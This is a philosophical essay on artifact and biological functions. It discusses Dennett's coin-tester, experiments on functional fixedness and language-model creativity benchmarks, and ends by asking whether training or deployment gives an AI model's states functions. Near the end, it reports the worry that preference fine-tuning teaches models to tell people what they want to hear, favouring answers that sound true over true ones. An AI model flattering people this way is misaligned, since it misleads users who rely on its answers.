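Eaton retells Larry Wright's case of a small nut that works loose in an engine and falls under the screw that adjusts a valve. The valve was badly adjusted, and the nut happens to correct it. A full explanation of how this engine now runs has to mention the nut, so by Cummins's definition, adjusting the valve is the nut's function in that engine. Boorse's account seems to give the same result, if a smoothly running engine serves the driver's goals.

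Eaton denies that adjusting the valve is the nut's *proper* function, and she is surely right. But Cummins's definition only identifies what the nut contributes, without implying that the nut is supposed to do anything. A mechanic needs to know about that contribution because the engine will run badly if she removes the nut. The revised goal account excludes the nut, since nuts as a type don't regularly adjust valves. A conventionalist excludes it too, at least until mechanics start putting nuts there on purpose. If the manufacturer then supplies nuts for this job because they have done it well, even Eaton can say that those nuts are for adjusting valves.

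Broken artifacts present the opposite difficulty. A cracked float that fills with water can't move the arm, so by Cummins's definition moving the arm isn't its function. Boorse says the same of any broken artifact until someone repairs it, and Eaton's objection about what "repair" means applies to both. Cummins accepts that people may properly say a device is for preventing accidents even when it can't prevent any. He takes them to be talking about what somebody intended, and deliberately leaves that sense of "for" out of his account.

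Science probably cannot do without a notion of normal, proper function. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains work use both this notion and a minimal notion of function, and that neither is the one Cummins defined.

Some philosophers have tried to explain malfunction without appealing to a thing's history. Dong and Piccinini report Brandon Conley's proposal that a thing malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar things play in similar systems. On this view, a cracked cistern float is broken because floats in other cisterns move the arms they are attached to. The proposal works well for floats, but it depends on which things count as similar. A soup spoon with a hole in it malfunctions if it is compared with other soup spoons, but it may not if it is compared with the slotted spoons used to lift olives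 out of a jar.

In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) bases a trait's function on what the trait would contribute if it worked. He avoids comparing a thing with others of its type because he thinks people can't identify the type without already knowing the function. On his account, a trait has the function of doing F if doing F helps the organism survive and reproduce in the closest possible situations where the trait does F, provided those situations are close to the actual one. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping, because pumping would help, and the same goes for Swampman's heart.

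Nanay offers this as an account of biological traits. If we replaced survival and reproduction with the owner's aims, the account would give artifacts too many functions. For example, a fire extinguisher would have the function of propping open the kitchen door on any day when its owner had her hands full.

### The two-bitser in Panama

A thing can also go from malfunctioning to working properly without changing. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a coin-tester from an American drinks machine, which he calls a *two-bitser* because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. A US quarter puts the device into an internal state that Dennett labels Q, and the device accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put it into Q, and it sometimes rejects good quarters. These mistakes follow the same laws of physics as the successes. Accepting a slug is a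 mistake only because the people who design, own and use the device want it to detect quarters.

Suppose the device ends up in a drinks machine in Panama. Quarter-balboas have a different design from US quarters, but those minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, because American mints struck them from the metal stock for quarters. They too put the device into Q. Quarter-balboas counted as slugs in the United States, but in Dennett's Panama US quarters do. At some point, accepting a quarter-balboa must have stopped being an error, although nothing inside the device had changed.

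The theories disagree about when this happened.

| Source of function | When accepting a balboa stops being an error |
| --- | --- |
| The original maker's intention | Never |
| The intention of whoever adopts the device | When somebody decides to use it for balboas |
| A history of copying alone | When people make or keep such devices because they accept balboas |
| Regular use | When people in Panama regularly buy drinks with balboas from machines that contain it |
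| Contribution to a goal (Boorse) | With the first balboa that helps the owner to sell drinks |
| Role in a system (Cummins) | It was never an error, because the definition sets no standard |

In the last row, accepting balboas is a function of the device from the first coin, relative to an analysis of how the machine sells drinks in Panama. Accepting slugs was likewise already a function of the device in the United States, relative to an analysis of how thieves got free drinks.

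Dennett, who sides with Millikan here, says that the device's function depends on how it got to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could recognise balboas, then recognising balboas is what it is for, and the first balboa it accepts is a success. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. It becomes a balboa detector when the people in charge notice that it is useful and put it to work, which may happen almost at once.

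Dennett then asks whether a memory would make a difference, such as a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service and isn't reset before the flight. It wouldn't, because the counter records how often the device has gone into Q, not what Q was for. A device that the Panamanian government had ordered specially could be identical inside. He concludes that there is no "deeper" fact about what the device really detects, beyond the facts about what people have wanted from it, which leaves only the practical question of how best to talk.

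Many of his opponents, including Searle and Jerry Fodor, accept this for vending machines but not for people. They hold that a man who thinks he sees a horse really is thinking of a horse, whatever anyone might select him for. Dennett replies that natural selection designed people much as engineers design machines, so the meaning of people's inner states also depends on what those states were good for. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal from its eye is wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means "small dark moving thing". Dennett thinks if the evidence about function supports two such readings equally well, neither is the true one.

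The two-bitser gives good support to the claim that a device's function depends on more than the device itself. Intentionalists, who look to intentions, and etiological theorists, who look to ancestors, already accept this. The example gives less support to the claim that sometimes no fact settles what a thing is for. Dennett specifies who chose the device and why, so his verdicts about the two shipments are quite definite. A case with no answer might be an owner who bought a crate of old devices because they were cheap, knew they would take balboas and didn't care. Even if nothing settles what his devices are for on their first day, there can be an answer for a device that a franchise chose for balboas and has kept for ten years because it accepts them.

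### Two kinds of function

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Preston responded to this variety in a 1998 paper by accepting that artifacts have both proper functions, which depend on a history of copying, and *system functions*, which she takes from Cummins. The proper function of plates is to hold food. But people also put plates under potted plants to catch the water, or stack them on slices of aubergine to press out the moisture, and these are system functions. Preston doesn't add a condition about intentions to either kind.

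This distinction removes much of the conflict. The nut has a system function in the engine, although adjusting valves is not its proper function. The cracked float has kept its proper function but lost its system function, so Boorse and Eaton are each right about one kind of function. The cook's fork functions as a scrubber in her kitchen but is still an eating utensil. Even the first working zipper, which had no proper function on Preston's theory, had the system function of fastening clothes.

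New devices that don't work remain a problem for Preston's theory. An inventor's failed can opener has no history of copying and contributes nothing to any system, so the theory implies that it isn't for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that such prototypes are one of Millikan's main reasons for holding that things can derive functions from intentions.

Millikan answered Preston in 1999 with *Wings, Spoons, Pills, and Quills*, which shares the subtitle *A Pluralist Theory of Function* with Preston's paper. Both philosophers, then, accept more than one kind of function. Millikan regards Cummins's notion as different from her own notion of proper function but equally legitimate. She has complained that other writers treat the two notions as rivals, or suppose that she applies them to different sets of things. In her view a heart has functions of both kinds, but only its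 proper functions set a standard it can fail to meet.

They still disagree about derived functions. Suppose a woman puts a dinner plate under her fern to catch water. If her intention gives the plate a derived proper function, then the plate is now supposed to catch water, and Preston's distinction may not hold. Millikan could reply that a derived function belongs to whatever an intention produces, and that the woman has produced an arrangement of plate and pot but not the plate. A potter who made an identical plate to go under a fern would have given it that function.

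Pluralism makes exaptation easier to describe. Gould and Vrba had to call the shade under a heron's wing an effect. A pluralist can say that shading the water is a system function of the wing, because it helps explain how herons catch fish, without claiming that selection built the wing for it. A new use can also begin without ending the old function. When drivers first charged their phones from the lighter socket, charging phones became a system function of the socket, well before it became a proper function.

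But pluralism leaves open how much copying it takes for a system function to become a proper one, and which kind of function people mean when they ask what a thing is for. The second question sometimes matters. Suppose the socket in a driver's car lights cigarettes perfectly but charges her phone so slowly that the battery runs down anyway. On Preston's theory nothing is wrong with the socket, because it performs its proper function and a system function sets no standard it could fail to meet. But if everyone she knows relies on such sockets to charge their phones, she may reasonably feel she has a complaint, even though no carmaker has yet fitted a socket for that purpose.

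## How people and machines find uses for things

*Function-seeking* can start from an object or from a purpose. A woman who finds a round metal socket in the dashboard of an old car she has bought may wonder what it is for, and she can get the answer wrong. If her phone is dead, she may instead look for something in the car to charge it with, and anything that works will do. The Martian archaeologist's search was of the first kind, and that of the cook who picked up a fork to scrape a burned pot was of the second.

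### The design stance

In 1971 Dennett named the *design stance*, a way of predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has a design suited to some job and will work as designed. A traveller can predict that a drinks machine will accept her quarter without knowing how the coin-tester works. Someone with an unknown object reasons in the other direction, from what the object would do well to what its designer had in mind. Casler and Kelemen (2005) write that adults who meet an unfamiliar gadget tend to presume that it has a purpose closely tied to its designer's intentions.

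Psychologists borrowed Dennett's phrase "the design stance" for a more specific claim, that people decide what an artifact is by asking what its designer intended. Dennett himself doesn't think the designer's intentions settle the question. Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008), in *Artifacts and Original Intent*, quote his remark that the inventor "is just another user", whose intentions are of merely historical interest if other people find better uses. One can therefore adopt Dennett's stance, and treat the designer's intention as a good clue to what a thing does well, without holding that it determines what the thing is for.

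Paul Bloom's intentional-historical theory of 1996 gives the maker a special place. As Barrett and colleagues explain it, Bloom began by arguing that neither looks nor performance can settle whether something is a clock. Some clocks have round faces, some are digital, and some are shaped like footballs. A broken clock is still a clock, and a tree's shadow isn't one even if it tells the time. Bloom concluded that people treat looks and performance as evidence that somebody made the thing to be a clock.

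In Bloom's theory, the relevant intention is to make a thing of a certain kind. A person can make a chair for a museum without intending anyone to sit on it, and intending one person to sit on it would not distinguish a chair from a stool. His theory is therefore about what a thing *is*, like Thomasson's account of artifact kinds, and allows a chair that isn't for sitting on.

### Teapots, nets and hammocks

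Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, tested whether people classify an object by the purpose its maker intended. In one story, a woman makes something for watering flowers and another woman uses it to make tea, and participants decide whether it is a watering can or a teapot. According to Barrett and colleagues, the 16 adults in the first experiment went by the original purpose about 80 per cent of the time. Six-year-olds also favoured the original purpose, while younger children showed no preference.

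People may doubt that anyone would make tea in a watering can, and sixteen adults is a small sample. Barrett and colleagues therefore wrote stories with more plausible changes of use and gave them to 24 adults in Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon and 108 students in Sheffield. In one story, a man makes an object out of string to catch fish. The river carries it away. Another man finds it, hangs it between two trees and always uses it for resting. Participants had to say whether the object was a fishing net or a hammock.

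Some participants read a version in which the finder's whole community hangs up string objects of this kind to rest in. If people go by what a community does with a thing, many more participants should have called the object a hammock after reading this version.

| Participants | Chose the original kind: one finder | Chose the original kind: whole community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuar adults (24) | 75.0% | 70.8% |
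| UK students (108) | 64.4% | 59.7% |

The community's habits made little difference, and neither drop was statistically significant. All four figures are above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but other results make the preference look less secure. The final question always named the two kinds in the same order, and the students chose the object's original kind only 51 per cent of the time when it was named second. The students also differed considerably, and 51 of the 108 sided with the maker in half of their stories or fewer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some people may follow the maker while others follow the community.

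Other experiments asked children directly what objects are for. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000) describes studies in which children saw drawings of unfamiliar objects. One object had been made to trap bugs, but its owner now collected raindrops in it. In Deborah Kelemen's study, adults picked the original function 86 per cent of the time and four-year-olds 61 per cent. German and Johnson found that five-year-olds picked the old and new functions equally often. When the new activity was an accident, these children chose the original function, so they weren't simply choosing the latest thing to happen.

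Psychologists disagree about when children begin to defer to designers. Some find this even in young children, while others think it comes after the age of five (Defeyter, Hearing and German, 2009). One reason may be that the experiments test different things. Susan Gelman and Bloom told three-year-olds about a newspaper folded into the shape of a hat. The children were more likely to call it a hat if the folding was deliberate than if it was accidental. This shows that they care whether someone meant to make the object, but it doesn't show whose intention they would follow if its maker and a later user disagreed.

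### What such judgements can show

The net in the story was made to catch fish, and its maker followed his people's way of making nets, so an intentionalist and an etiological theorist will both call it a net. The experiment gives some evidence that people don't sort artifacts by current use alone, but it can't show whether they care about the maker's intention or the history of copying. To separate the two, an experiment would need a case where they differ, such as a man who copies his neighbours' fishing nets exactly but means to carry melons in his. If people still called it a fishing net, that would suggest that copying matters more to them than the maker's intention.

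The question about nets and hammocks is also about what kind of thing the object is. Someone could consistently say that it is a fishing net and that it is now for sleeping in. A forced choice rules out that answer and the one many people would probably prefer, that it's a net someone uses as a hammock. Barrett and colleagues worry that respondents may be guessing why anyone would ask such an odd question. Kelemen's question about the bug trap is closer to the philosophical dispute because it is about function.

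Even if everyone agreed about what things are for, that would show only how people think about function. Millikan could accept that all adults defer to designers about what an artifact is for and still maintain that functions depend on histories of copying. The results matter more to a philosopher who argues from what "we" would say about forks and phonographs. If a third of respondents say something else, that philosopher needs a further reason for siding with the majority. Money is an exception, because a survey of what people accept would be direct evidence of what a banknote is for.

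### The candle and the box

In a problem the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945, people were given candles, matches and a box of tacks, and had to fix a candle to a vertical surface so that it would burn. The best solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. People were slower and less likely to think of this when the tacks came in the box than when the box and tacks lay separately on the table. Duncker called this difficulty *functional fixedness*. Knowing what an object is normally for makes it harder to see what else it could do.

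German and Defeyter suggest that people looking for a platform may pass over the box because they have been thinking of it as a container. To solve the problem, they must think of the box as something flat and sturdy, as a platform needs to be, rather than something that opens and shuts. In a related puzzle, the solution is to tie a hammer to a cord and use it as a pendulum. One theory is that the solver's thoughts spread from "hammer" to the more general "tool" and "artifact", and from there to "clock" and "pendulum".

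German and Defeyter gave 60 children a similar problem. A toy bear called Bobo wanted a toy lion from a high shelf, but he was short and couldn't jump. Bobo's things included building blocks, a ball, a pencil, a coin and a small wooden box. A tower of blocks alone was too low, but he could reach the lion from blocks stacked on the upturned box. The other things started inside the box for half the children and beside it for the rest. Each condition had ten children of each age, though one seven-year-old was excluded because of an error by the experimenter.

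| Age | Things in the box: used it as a step | Mean time | Things beside the box: used it as a step | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60% | 44.5 s | 80% | 55.8 s |
| 6 | 60% | 113.8 s | 90% | 50.7 s |
| 7 | 40% | 115.3 s | 89% | 28.9 s |

Seven-year-olds who had seen the box used as a container took about four times as long to use it as a step as those who had seen it empty. Seeing the box full made no reliable difference to the five-year-olds, who were faster than the older children in that condition. These times leave out children who never used the box, so the oldest group's 115 seconds is based on only four children. But the same laboratory repeated the experiment twice, with a total of 100 five- and seven-year-olds. About two-thirds of the younger children used the box in each condition. Of the older children, 89 per cent used it when it had been empty and only 18 per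 cent when it had been full.

German and Defeyter think that young children have a looser idea of function, on which any goal that someone pursues with an object can be what it is for. This would connect the two kinds of search, because the five-year-olds were as willing to call the bug trap a rain collector as a bug trap, and children of that age are also free of fixedness. Children can demonstrate what everyday objects are for at two and explain it at four, so it is unlikely that five-year-olds are free of fixedness because they don't yet know that boxes are for holding things. But no child took part in both studies, and much else changes between five and seven, so the connection remains a plausible guess.

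People with few specialised tools also show functional fixedness. German and Barrett (2005), in *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, tested Shuar adolescents with an average age of 16. In one of the problems, described in Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, a river separates a bear from a rabbit, and only a spoon is long enough to reach across. The adolescents took longer to choose the spoon when they had first seen it in its normal use. This result counts against explaining fixedness by an abundance of specialised tools. German and Barrett also suggest that design function may be central to how people everywhere think about artifacts, but evidence from one more society can't establish that.

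### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that living things can find new uses for objects and that algorithms cannot. They begin with *affordances*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer an agent. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. A use for an object is one kind of affordance. The argument has three premises:

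1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
2. An algorithm can find only uses that follow from the properties and relations already built into it.
3. Organisms can find uses that do not follow from any such stock.

A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a paint can, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues argue that no one could complete such lists beforehand, because the uses depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing. They don't claim that the lists are infinite. Someone who knows that a block is heavy enough to hold down papers can't infer from this that its corner will break a coconut.

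Roli and colleagues argue that people can also analyse a finished object in different ways, depending on what they take it to be for. Someone who sees a car as a means of transport will divide it into engine, wheels and other parts that help it move, while someone who sees it as a device for frying eggs on the hot engine will divide it differently. Cummins had already defined functions relative to an analysis, and Roli and colleagues add that there is no single correct analysis to start from.

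Roli and colleagues defend the premise about algorithms by comparing a program to a set of Lego bricks. The bricks combine in an enormous number of ways, but always by the same studs and sockets. With sticky tape and a knife, somebody could make them into any shape, and no list of parts and connections would cover all the possibilities. A planning program could deduce that an engine block will open a coconut if its designers had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but Roli and colleagues say the program would not have discovered anything.

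The first premise is plausible, but it doesn't show that algorithms can't handle uses. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a short program that applies rules of grammar can produce new ones. Roli and colleagues would call this recombination, like building with bricks. But whether cutting a brick is beyond a program depends on how the program represents the brick. If it represents a lump of plastic of a certain size and hardness, it can also represent the two halves. Roli and colleagues reply that people can always extend a model in this way but never finish extending it. That seems right, but a person who wants to open a coconut needs only one use of an engine block that works, not a complete list of uses.

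Their robot example has a similar weakness. A robot has to open coconuts and has only an engine block. It may bump into the block at random and register that it is hard and sharp, but it cannot tell that this matters and that moving the block to the left doesn't. It can't measure its progress either, since the early steps bring no partial success. Roli and colleagues say that reaching the goal would therefore be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". That would make the robot's search slow, but they conclude that the robot cannot find the use at all. People also find uses by luck sometimes, as Spencer did with the magnetron and Sheskin with thalidomide.

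*Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) treats the same problem as one of inference. On this account, an object makes certain actions physically possible whether or not anyone notices. An agent estimates these possibilities from limited evidence and chooses the action it most confidently predicts will be most useful. It finds new uses by making better estimates, and the account doesn't require the agent to be alive. Roli and colleagues would object that this leaves out how the agent comes to consider the relevant property.

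### Testing language models

The psychologists' fixedness problems inspired a test for machines. In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write 1,683 everyday problems in which the obvious tool is missing or unsuitable. They also had it make the problems harder in stages by ruling out easy solutions and adding distracting objects. People then judged that 1,306 of the problems were solvable and that 1,073 of those required using an object in a way it wasn't designed for, such as using a wine bottle as a rolling pin.

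On the solvable problems, human judges rated 18.9 per cent of GPT-4's answers both workable and efficient, and 37.5 per cent unworkable. One proposal was to lift out an egg yolk with chopsticks. Tian and colleagues then compared seven models with 252 people in the UK on 323 of the problems. A randomly chosen human answer was right 65.1 per cent of the time, while most of the models were right 35 to 42 per cent of the time.

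Much of the human lead in finding uses came from problems that have no solution. GPT-4 rarely recognised these and suggested something anyway. When Tian and colleagues collected several answers to each problem, GPT-4 was slightly better on average than the human participants at producing a workable solution, though often an inefficient one. The researchers suggest that functional fixedness may have held people back. People tended either to solve a problem perfectly or to fail completely. They did best with household tasks, while GPT-4 was stronger in areas such as fishing and gardening.

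Language models may also show fixedness. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model produces each word from the words before it, so its first idea may shape the ones that follow, much as one idea primes the next in a person. If so, the cause differs from that in Duncker's experiment, where people were stuck on what the box was for, not on their own first answer.

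The newer tests look more closely at why a proposed use should work. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 describe about 3,800 household objects part by part, including each part's properties and possible uses. This produced about 157,000 uses, both normal and improvised. The researchers then picked a use, had GPT-5.2 write a situation that calls for it, and placed the right object among others. A model taking the test is given the situation and a description of every object's parts, and must choose the right object and part. To open a sealed box, for example, it might have to choose the tip of a key.

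Across about 14,000 tasks, ten models chose the right object 51 per cent of the time on average, but both the right object and the right part only 19 per cent of the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62 and 26 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 52 and 18 per cent, although it had written the answer key. But when it chose correctly, another model rated its explanation of the use well above Qwen's. All the models did better when the improvised use was a common one.

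Some of the failures may be reasonable answers. The test accepts only one object and one part, which a language model selected as the best available, partly because the use was safe and typical. Opening the box with the jagged edge of the key might work and still score nothing. Even so, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), which adds pictures to such tasks, similarly finds that models may propose a plausible use without checking that the chosen part has the properties it needs. GPT-4's use of chopsticks was an earlier example.

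Telling a model to go through the parts and their properties step by step has helped only a little. Qian and colleagues tried this with the small model GPT-4.1-mini on 100 of the MacGyver problems. Its average feasibility score rose from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, but its answers did worse in comparisons of creative reasoning. When *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* repeated the comparison with pictures, the same model's creativity improved slightly. Both experiments used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and the differences are too small to show whether such instructions make a model more inventive.

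### What the tests say about the argument

These results bear on the premise that an algorithm can find only uses that follow from what is already built into it. They do not challenge the first premise, since even 157,000 uses are not all the uses of 3,800 objects.

CreativityBench is a poor test of the premise about algorithms, because it gives each model the relevant properties of every part. Roli and colleagues agree that an algorithm can succeed under those conditions, so a correct answer doesn't refute them, nor does a wrong answer support them, since the model has missed a use it could have found from the information it was given. Barve and Wagner's simulations of metabolism also worked from a fixed list of possibilities.

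MacGyver is more informative because the models had no inventory of properties to choose from, and human judges assessed whatever they proposed. GPT-4 produced workable solutions about as often as people did, though nobody had given it a rule for using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. This counts against the premise if "built in" means that designers must have explicitly supplied the relevant properties and rules, as they would for a planning program.

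Roli and colleagues mean something broader. They say that the training data and the designers' chosen measure of success *implicitly* fix the possibilities of a system that learns from data. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later defence of the same position, likewise holds that algorithms can solve only problems whose terms are explicitly or implicitly coded in advance. GPT-4's training text no doubt mentioned bottles, dough and rolling, and perhaps even this use.

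Under the broader meaning, any use a model comes up with, however surprising, can be called implicit in its training, so no test could count against the premise. The same standard would threaten the claim about organisms. Someone who cracks her first coconut on an engine block already knew that corners are hard and that shells break, so her discovery was implicit in what she had learned. To keep the contrast, Roli and colleagues need a way to tell which discoveries were implicit that doesn't depend on knowing whether a person or a machine made them.

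They also hold that an algorithm can't want anything, so it has no goals that would make one property of an engine block matter more than another. These tests can't settle whether that's true, because each one gives the model a goal. Spencer wasn't trying to solve a problem when the magnetron melted his candy bar, and he had to recognize for himself that the effect might be useful.

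## Whether training or deployment gives an AI system its function

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly to predict text, and Tian and colleagues later had it look for new uses for wine bottles. Philosophers disagree about whether either activity is the function of such a model. Like the phonograph, a trained model has makers, a history and users, which can suggest different functions. Its history is also unusual, because training shaped its inner parts without anyone designing them.

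Most philosophers who have taken up this question came to it by asking whether anything inside a language model represents the world. When a chatbot answers a question about Paris, some pattern in the network might stand for the city, or only for the word "Paris" and the words that usually appear near it. According to a family of theories called *teleosemantics*, what an inner state represents depends on its function, so anyone who applies these theories to a chatbot has to decide what its inner states are for.

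### Why representation seems to need functions

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain the difference partly by the fact that a representation can be wrong, while smoke can't. Functions make room for error because a thing can fail to do what it is for. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in the scene, and evolution favoured them because their firing carried information about edges. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and a neuron that fires where there is no edge misrepresents the scene. The journal version (2026) accordingly sets two conditions for representation. A state must carry information about a thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

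In a language model, the candidates are the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to work out from the activations alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activations for a square, the model began to predict moves that suited the altered board.

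This shows that the activations carry information about the board and that the model uses it. Whether carrying it is their function depends on whether training can give functions to parts of a network. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a state can represent something in this sense even if the model has no mind and understands nothing.

### One training step

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She fell and broke her leg", and the model has processed the text up to "her". It gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. One step might go as follows, with only three candidate words and invented figures.

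| Next word | Probability before | Change to its score | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leg | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.46 |
| arm | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.23 |
| promise | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.31 |

The *loss* measures how badly the model did. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word, so it starts at −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The training procedure, *gradient descent*, calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each word's score increased slightly. This slope is the word's probability minus 1 for the correct word, and the word's probability for each of the others. The procedure moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, and the loss falls to about 0.78.

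A real model computes its scores from billions of weights, so the procedure works backwards through the network to find the slope for each weight *w*. It then applies the same rule to all of them:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

The number η, the learning rate, keeps each step small. Developers repeat the step over an enormous quantity of text.

The training procedure takes one network, calculates which way to change its weights, and overwrites the old ones. It doesn't make many variants, test them and keep the best, so nothing in it corresponds to a population. Millikan requires that some members of a population had a trait while others lacked it, and that those with the trait did better because of it. Training doesn't literally meet this requirement.

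Goldstein and Levinstein maintain that training is close enough to selection to confer functions. They grant that mutations arise at random while training moves the weights towards lower loss, but they think this difference is irrelevant. They argue that in both cases an optimisation process "creates a clear sense of a goal", and with it a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of that goal. They seem right that randomness doesn't matter, since toolmakers often improve a tool on purpose and Eaton still counts the result as variation for people to select from. Artiga's umbrella example also suggests that an artifact can have a function without ever having competed with alternatives.

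But optimisation alone can't give something a function. A ball rolling into a valley also moves step by step to a low point, and its position there isn't for anything. The better argument is that the loss measures something the network does. A weight has its value because of the outputs that earlier values produced, which is close to the "because" in Wright's formula, whereas the ball's position doesn't depend on how well the ball performed. A sceptic may answer that the loss counts as a measure of performance only because engineers chose it. This makes functions from training depend partly on people's choices, but so do the functions of traits that breeders selected, such as a basset hound's ears.

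Many current etiological theories don't require a population. According to a 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, they also allow functions to come from other processes that stabilise a state because of what it does, such as learning from feedback. Gradient descent plainly fits that description.

Even so, not everything that survives training has a function. Developers start the weights at random values, and some weights may affect the loss so little that training hardly moves them. Such weights resemble the old wing pattern of Kitcher's moths, which survived by luck. Each training step also has side effects. The step that made "leg" more probable slightly altered what the network does with thousands of other sentences, although the loss at that step did not depend on them. Some of a model's abilities may therefore be by-products, like the heart's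 thumping.

Companies also select models in a more ordinary way, by training several versions, releasing the one they like best, and copying it onto many machines. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that AI systems go through this kind of selection at least as much as other artifacts do, since engineers make so many choices in building them. Someone who doubts that gradient descent is selection could still accept that this process gives models functions. But those functions would belong to whole models, and it would take a further argument to show that the activations have functions too.

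### From predicting words to getting things right

If training confers functions, then the obvious function of a language model is to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its *proximate* function. Success at it depends only on the text. If the next word is "promise", the model succeeds by predicting "promise", even if the text is false. They distinguish this from *ultimate* functions, which are broader things the model does by predicting words, such as describing the world accurately. The car socket's functions are related in the same way, since it keeps phones running by supplying current. To show that a model's states can be about the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière need to explain where functions directed at the world would come from.

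Their main answer is fine-tuning on human preferences, which they illustrate with a simplified case. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions. People read pairs of its answers and mark the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected answers less probable. Some patterns of activation survive the fine-tuning because they carry information about the facts, which helps the model give true answers. Carrying that information becomes their function, so the model can now be wrong about the world as well as about the next word.

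This doesn't require the model to be reliable. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts can still have states that are for tracking facts, just as a deaf ear is still for hearing. Developers usually also train for helpfulness, which depends on the world as accuracy does, because whether advice helps someone depends on what happens when she follows it.

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher who replied to an earlier version of the argument, found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about the world, since pre-trained models were already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs is a separate question from what its states are for. This is a good answer, because a drinks franchise in Panama could give Dennett's coin-tester a new function without improving it.

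It is harder to say what the human raters select *for*, because the procedure records which answer a rater marked but not the reason. Setting out the case for scepticism, Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage of training as teaching models "to tell people what they want to hear". If raters choose an answer because it sounds true, then states that make answers sound true will survive alongside states that track the truth. In the simplified case, the raters check the facts, so truth explains their choices. In practice, a pharmacist can check an answer about doses, but someone without her training may have to judge it by its tone. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to subjects where the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. One model might therefore have some states whose function is to get doses right and others whose function is only to please people who ask about wine.

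Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their later blog post about the paper, raised a different worry. Engineers also tune the controller that keeps an industrial oven at the right temperature, and they too keep the settings that work. If fine-tuning gives functions to a chatbot's states, tuning should give them to the controller's states as well. An etiological theorist can agree, since a controller's settings surely are for something. Kryszak's more important point is that a human being judges success in both cases. The standard therefore comes from people, even if the meaning of a particular state doesn't depend on how users interpret it, though this doesn't refute the theory.

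Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes produce functions directed at the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network needs far fewer weights to track the situations than to memorise the descriptions. Training to predict text should therefore favour states that track situations. Their best example is Othello-GPT, because tracking the board is an efficient way to predict legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the model did not just memorise games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on games that began with one the researchers had left out of its training. Ordinary writing lacks Othello's strict rules, however, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas.

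They also accept what their theory implies about models without a history. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random weights that happen to match a finished chatbot's exactly. This *Swamp LLM*, named after Davidson's Swampman, would give the same answers as the chatbot, but its states would have no functions and represent nothing. In a milder case, a network trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as a fine-tuned chatbot. Any state that got its function from fine-tuning in the chatbot would lack that function in the duplicate. The theory is consistent, but it would not help a hospital that had installed the duplicate, because the hospital would find the same mistakes in the answers and have the same reasons to want them corrected.

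### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* takes the hospital's side. "Metasemantics" is the study of what gives states or words their meaning, and the paper proposes that in AI systems meaning depends on people's purposes, not on training. It defines two kinds of function:

- A system has the *system-level deployment function* of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
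- A component has the *component-level deployment function* of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions is therefore for answering factual questions, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. The definition for components is close to Cummins's, except that Cummins let the analyst choose which capacity of the system to explain, while here it has to be one that people want from the system.

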